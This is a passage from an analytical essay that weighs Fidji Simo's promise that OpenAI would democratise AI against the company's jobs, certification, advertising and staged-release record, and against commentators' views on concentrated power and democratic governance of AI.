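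A spokesperson said the Jobs Platform could be ready by mid-2026 (Fortune, 2025). In a written statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives in January 2026, Chaya Nayak, who ran both schemes at OpenAI, said the company planned to launch it "soon" and repeated the goal of 10 million (*Testimony of Chaya Nayak*, 2026). Two months later Simo told staff to stop pursuing side quests, and Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* lists the jobs platform among them. There is no sign that the platform has launched.

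OpenAI has made more progress on the certifications. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) began piloting a course called AI Foundations with employers and public bodies, including Walmart, John Deere and the Delaware governor's office. But according to OpenAI's help pages, the ChatGPT app for earning these credentials is open only to invited organisations with Enterprise or Edu accounts. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can take free courses at the company's online Academy, most of which last half an hour to two hours. Those who pass get badges, but OpenAI states that these "are not certifications". When OpenAI (2026) added three Academy courses in June, it pitched them mainly to organisations training their staff. To certify 10 million people by the end of 2030, the company would have to average 2 million a year from 2026.

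Even if OpenAI reaches its target, the benefit to workers is uncertain. Nayak told the committee that people with AI skills can earn up to 50% more, but those people may already have been in better-paid careers. A certificate can also help one applicant get a job over another without adding any jobs, and it will help each holder less once millions of people have one.

### Buying back time

Simo uses Instacart as her model for how time-saving services can become affordable. She writes that in 2012, paying someone to shop for your groceries seemed like something for the very rich, but Instacart's customers now mirror the American population. She expects AI agents to bring a similar change to tasks such as researching a decision, planning a holiday or scheduling a tutor.

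Simo leaves out the Instacart workers who did the shopping. When a customer saved an hour, a worker spent much of that hour in a supermarket. A service like this shifts a chore from one person to another, which suits customers who value the time saved more than the fee. It can't free up time for everyone, because someone still has to do the shopping.

An AI agent uses computing power instead of another person's time, so it could in principle save time for everybody at once. This makes AI a better fit for Simo's argument than Instacart was. However, workers who used to run errands for pay might lose that income.

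Agents are also limited to tasks that software can do, such as comparing washing machines. Simo doesn't say how much of the nearly 20 hours a week that households spend on chores and errands goes on cooking, cleaning and laundry, which these agents can't do. Her examples, such as planning a holiday, are also tasks that most families do only occasionally.

OpenAI found even shopping difficult to automate. According to Axios, in March 2026 the company was shifting its consumer shopping features from handling purchases to helping people browse products. Help with browsing can save an evening of research, but Simo had promised agents that would complete whole tasks for people.

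OpenAI's figures are for time saved at work. In its December 2025 announcement of a new chief revenue officer, OpenAI (2025) reported that 75% of workers said AI had improved the speed or quality of their work, that many saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, and that heavy users saved more than 10 hours a week. An hour each working day would be five hours a week, a quarter of the time Simo says households spend on chores. But OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how the savings were measured, and people can badly misjudge what AI does for them, as the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment did.

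Time saved at work doesn't automatically belong to the worker either. Someone who finishes a report early usually gets another task instead of time off. Simo seems to expect this, since she writes in her essay on economic freedom that teams will "do far more in the same number of hours". The gain she forecasts there is extra output for the employer, which she doesn't mention in her essay on time.

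OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) is consistent with this. It finds that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these become a regular part of how they work with it. The company notes that if these tasks become regular responsibilities, jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. A marketing manager might enjoy being able to analyse her own sales data, but if the analysis becomes part of her job and she keeps all her other work, she has no more free time than before.

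People who set their own hours are better placed to keep the time they save. Shopify (2024), in its review of the year, quotes Carrie Morey, a bakery founder who could arrange the opening hours around her children's schedule because she owned the business. Simo singles out low-income families as needing time most. They often juggle several jobs, and many of them work shifts that someone else sets. They are most likely to gain time outside work, where they would keep the hour saved if an agent could fill in a benefits form or rearrange a dental appointment.

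## Would wide access prevent concentrated power, and what did commentators say?

AI could give most people better advice and cheaper tools and still leave more power with a few. Simo raises this danger, writing that every major technology shift can expand access to power but can also concentrate wealth and power further, usually among people "who already have money, credentials, and connections". Her remedy is to be "intentional" about how "we" build and share AI, starting by making the six keys widely available.

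Whether wide access would prevent concentrated power depends on who would hold that power. Simo describes well-off, well-connected people who get more out of a new technology than everyone else. If a banker has a superb AI assistant and a cleaner has none, giving the cleaner one partly fixes that problem. But power could also gather in the company that supplies both assistants. Wider access does nothing to prevent that and may speed it up, because each new user brings the supplier more influence and usually more revenue. Simo doesn't mention this possibility, although she was about to join one of the companies it most concerns.

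### Use, development, profits and decisions

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four things people can mean by "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, spreading the profits, and sharing decisions about how companies build, release and use it. One can happen without the others. For example, a billion people could use a chatbot while its investors keep the profits and its executives write its rules.

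Nearly all of Simo's essay is about people using AI. She comes closest to discussing profits when she calls for training workers and says that AI will help people start businesses. Both might raise people's incomes, but neither gives them a share of what AI companies earn. Seger and colleagues discuss more direct ways to share profits, such as a tax-funded basic income and a "windfall clause". Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if these reach something like 1% of the world's economic output, which today would be more than $1 trillion a year.

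Simo's essay covers access to AI in detail but doesn't say who should make decisions about it. At least two years earlier, in a sentence that Seger and colleagues quote, Altman had said he wanted people everywhere to have a fair part in governing AGI, as well as in using it and benefiting from it.

Seger and colleagues think governance matters most, because people might not always choose wide access. An AI tool for discovering drugs would directly help a fairly small number of researchers, and someone could use it to find new poisons. The public might prefer to restrict the tool to licensed laboratories and share the resulting medicines. They therefore suggest calling wide availability "broad accessibility" and keeping "democratisation" for shared decisions. By that standard, Simo's promise to "truly democratize knowledge" is a promise of broad accessibility. The difference hardly matters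 for algebra lessons, which almost nobody would vote to restrict, but it matters more as AI becomes capable of serious damage.

Ways of sharing such decisions already existed when Simo wrote her essay. Seger and colleagues describe assemblies of randomly selected people who mirror the population, hear from experts and then make recommendations. Meta had run a nearly global assembly of this kind. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) count Meta's forums and a similar project at OpenAI's rival Anthropic as first steps, and propose milestones for judging how far an organisation has gone in sharing decisions.

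There is still a good case for Simo's emphasis, because cheap, useful tools can give people some power over others as well as over their own lives. Seger and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can help people with little education or a poor grasp of the language write formal complaints. A tenant who sends her landlord a well-argued letter about a broken boiler is more likely to get it fixed. Her advantage shrinks if the landlord has AI write his reply, but she is still better off than when only he could afford a lawyer.

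Simo was also going to run products, so her first memo did not need to settle how the world should govern AI. But since she raised the concentration of power and said that today's choices would decide the outcome, she could have included a sentence on who gets to make those choices.

### A small and mostly friendly response

The essay drew little published comment, most of it favourable. *OpenAI Memo* (Crouse, 2025), an article for the technology site eWEEK, mainly summarised the essay. Crouse raised the common complaints that AI causes layoffs and undermines creativity, but answered them with quotations from Simo.

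Constellation Research read the essay as a product roadmap and expected OpenAI to build applications around its six themes. It argued that good applications would matter more as competing models became equally capable. It also praised Simo's humility in admitting that she had hired a tutor and a coach. Being able to hire a tutor from Stanford is also an example of the kind of advantage the essay discusses. Constellation thought Simo would be a useful buffer between the public and OpenAI's "sometimes tone deaf nerds".

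Gizmodo welcomed Simo's aim and thought her record at Instacart suggested she could get many people to use a product. But it said that if the best tools stayed behind a paywall, the wealthy would have them and everyone else would fall behind. It added that unnamed critics had warned that promises of democratisation often end in premium subscriptions and corporate control, and that AI might destroy jobs faster than it creates them. The point about corporate control addresses the main gap in Simo's argument, but Gizmodo gave it only half a sentence.

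Horesh (2025), an executive at a rival company, asked for more than access. *An Open Letter to Fidji Simo, Incoming CEO of Applications at OpenAI* called her message human and hopeful, then urged her to open OpenAI's models to inspection and to pay the artists, journalists and authors whose work AI companies rely on. In Seger and colleagues' terms, these are requests to share development and profits. Horesh is chief AI strategy officer at Bria, which sells image-generation AI trained only on licensed content, so the advice would have pushed OpenAI towards Bria's business model, though that doesn't make it wrong. Horesh also credits Simo with calling AI "the greatest engine of empowerment in history", but that phrase is not in the published essay. It seems to mix the essay's title with a line about the "biggest opportunity engine".

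Opening the models would take some control away from OpenAI but would be hard to reverse. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta tried to limit its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but a leak made it available to anyone about a week later. Once people can download a model, neither its maker nor a democratic government can easily stop them from misusing it.

The most sceptical response came from a technology journalist, who accepted in TechRadar's *Many people don’t feel comfortable opening up to family or friends* that AI can widen access to useful things, but worried about the power companies will gain as people tell them more about their private lives. The journalist recalled how easily people had used social media to influence an election, and asked what would happen when an AI that people relied on for support began to carry adverts. On this view, wide access can itself concentrate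 power, because a company learns more as more people confide in it.

Other critics made related arguments about AI in general, or about similar promises from Altman. The Decoder, an AI news site, objected that power can remain unequal even when nearly everyone has access to great intellectual ability, and that spreading the benefits would probably take political measures. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in big technology companies. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) gives a technical reason to expect such concentration. Computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1960s, but AI developers improve their models by using ever more computing power, data and electricity in larger data centres. Using AI can therefore become cheap even as only a few companies can afford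 to build the best models.

### A billion users and a billion dollars of advertising

Simo has much of the reach she wanted. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that more than a billion people a week were using ChatGPT by the end of August, about one in eight people alive. Most of them pay nothing. Earlier in the year, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one for every 18 users. The paywall that Gizmodo feared has not kept people away from the basic product.

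Paying users still get a better service. In January 2026 OpenAI offered subscribers to its $8-a-month Go plan more messages, image creation, file uploads and memory, and said it would keep adverts off its more expensive plans.

People with access to ChatGPT also differ greatly in how much they use it. According to OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), a typical "power user" uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user, applies ChatGPT to a wider range of tasks and can produce more valuable work as a result. OpenAI doesn't say who its power users are. If they are mostly well-paid professionals, ChatGPT could reach nearly everyone and still widen the gap that Simo hoped to close.

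OpenAI's executives defend advertising as a way to pay for access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes Sarah Friar, the finance chief, saying that the company's mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay". By August, adverts were bringing in $1 billion a year, or about a dollar for each weekly user, while a year of Go cost $96. The company's total revenue was about $25 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, published in April. In February, Simo had said that adverts would be a minority of revenue for "probably forever" (Heath, 2026). For now, adverts probably cover only a small part of what free users cost, and the rest has to come from subscribers, business customers and investors.

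The adverts TechRadar worried about arrived within a year, though with some protections. During the first tests, OpenAI ruled out adverts for anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, and near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. The subject rule would keep adverts away from much of what people might tell an AI coach, but perhaps not from a conversation about losing a job. In January, OpenAI planned to match adverts to the current conversation. By August, it could also use a person's other activity in ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings.

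Users can't easily check Simo's promise that adverts won't influence the answers. Even if OpenAI keeps it, the company now earns more if it is good at using what people tell ChatGPT to show them adverts they click on. That ability is a mild version of the power TechRadar described, and it grows as more people get access.

### Who gets the strongest models first?

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced a new family of models, GPT-5.6, but most of its users could not access them yet. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the US government had asked the company to begin with a small group of "trusted partners". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies. The most powerful version, Sol, was OpenAI's best model yet at cybersecurity work, which can help attackers as well as defenders.

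OpenAI expected to release the models widely within weeks and said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. A short delay does most people little harm, since someone who wants help with a tenancy agreement can use the previous model. Who made the decision matters more for Simo's argument. The restriction had some democratic basis, because American voters had elected the government that asked for it. But officials and a company settled the details, and most of ChatGPT's billion users must live outside the United States, which has only about 340 million people.

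Anthropic had made a similar decision in April, when it judged its Mythos model too good at finding security flaws to release widely. It gave access to selected organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (2026) called it deeply troubling that one firm could decide this alone. Both companies may have had good safety reasons, but the strongest tools still went first to organisations with plenty of money, credentials and connections, as Simo had warned could happen.

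### What Zuckerberg and Altman added

Nine days after Simo's essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, her former employer, published a letter with much the same message. The letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, promises everyone a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to help them pursue their own goals. Zuckerberg contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who, he says, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output".

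Both executives want to empower individuals with a product their own company would supply. Simo is clearer about inequality, since she says who usually gains from new technology and makes affordability a condition of success. Zuckerberg says more about openness, but only to warn that Meta will have to be careful about which models it lets people download. Neither discusses sharing decisions about AI.

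In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised and held by people. He prefers the second and, like Simo, wants to put AI in as many hands as possible. But he adds that access is not enough, and that key decisions about AI must come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs. He also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, which Simo never considers in her essay.

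OpenAI had also addressed profits in a policy paper published earlier that month. According to The New Republic, the paper's proposals included a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. The magazine doubted that OpenAI's lobbyists would fight for them. It also pointed out that another proposal, a "Right to AI", would help the company gain paying subscribers.

Warning about concentrated power has also become a way to compete. In a staff memo quoted by Platformer, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's story rested on the idea that "a small group of elites should control AI". On a podcast, Altman made a similar complaint about powerful companies, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that people took it as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

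Altman had already written in a blog post that April that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with that principle. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had fought attempts to regulate it "at every turn". It had lobbied against a California bill on safety standards and for a weaker EU AI Act. It had also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms, as long as it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

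Lobbying is a normal part of democratic politics, as the columnist partly concedes, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing a badly written bill. But in his statement, Altman doesn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over, such as when to release a powerful model or whether adverts may use people's past conversations.
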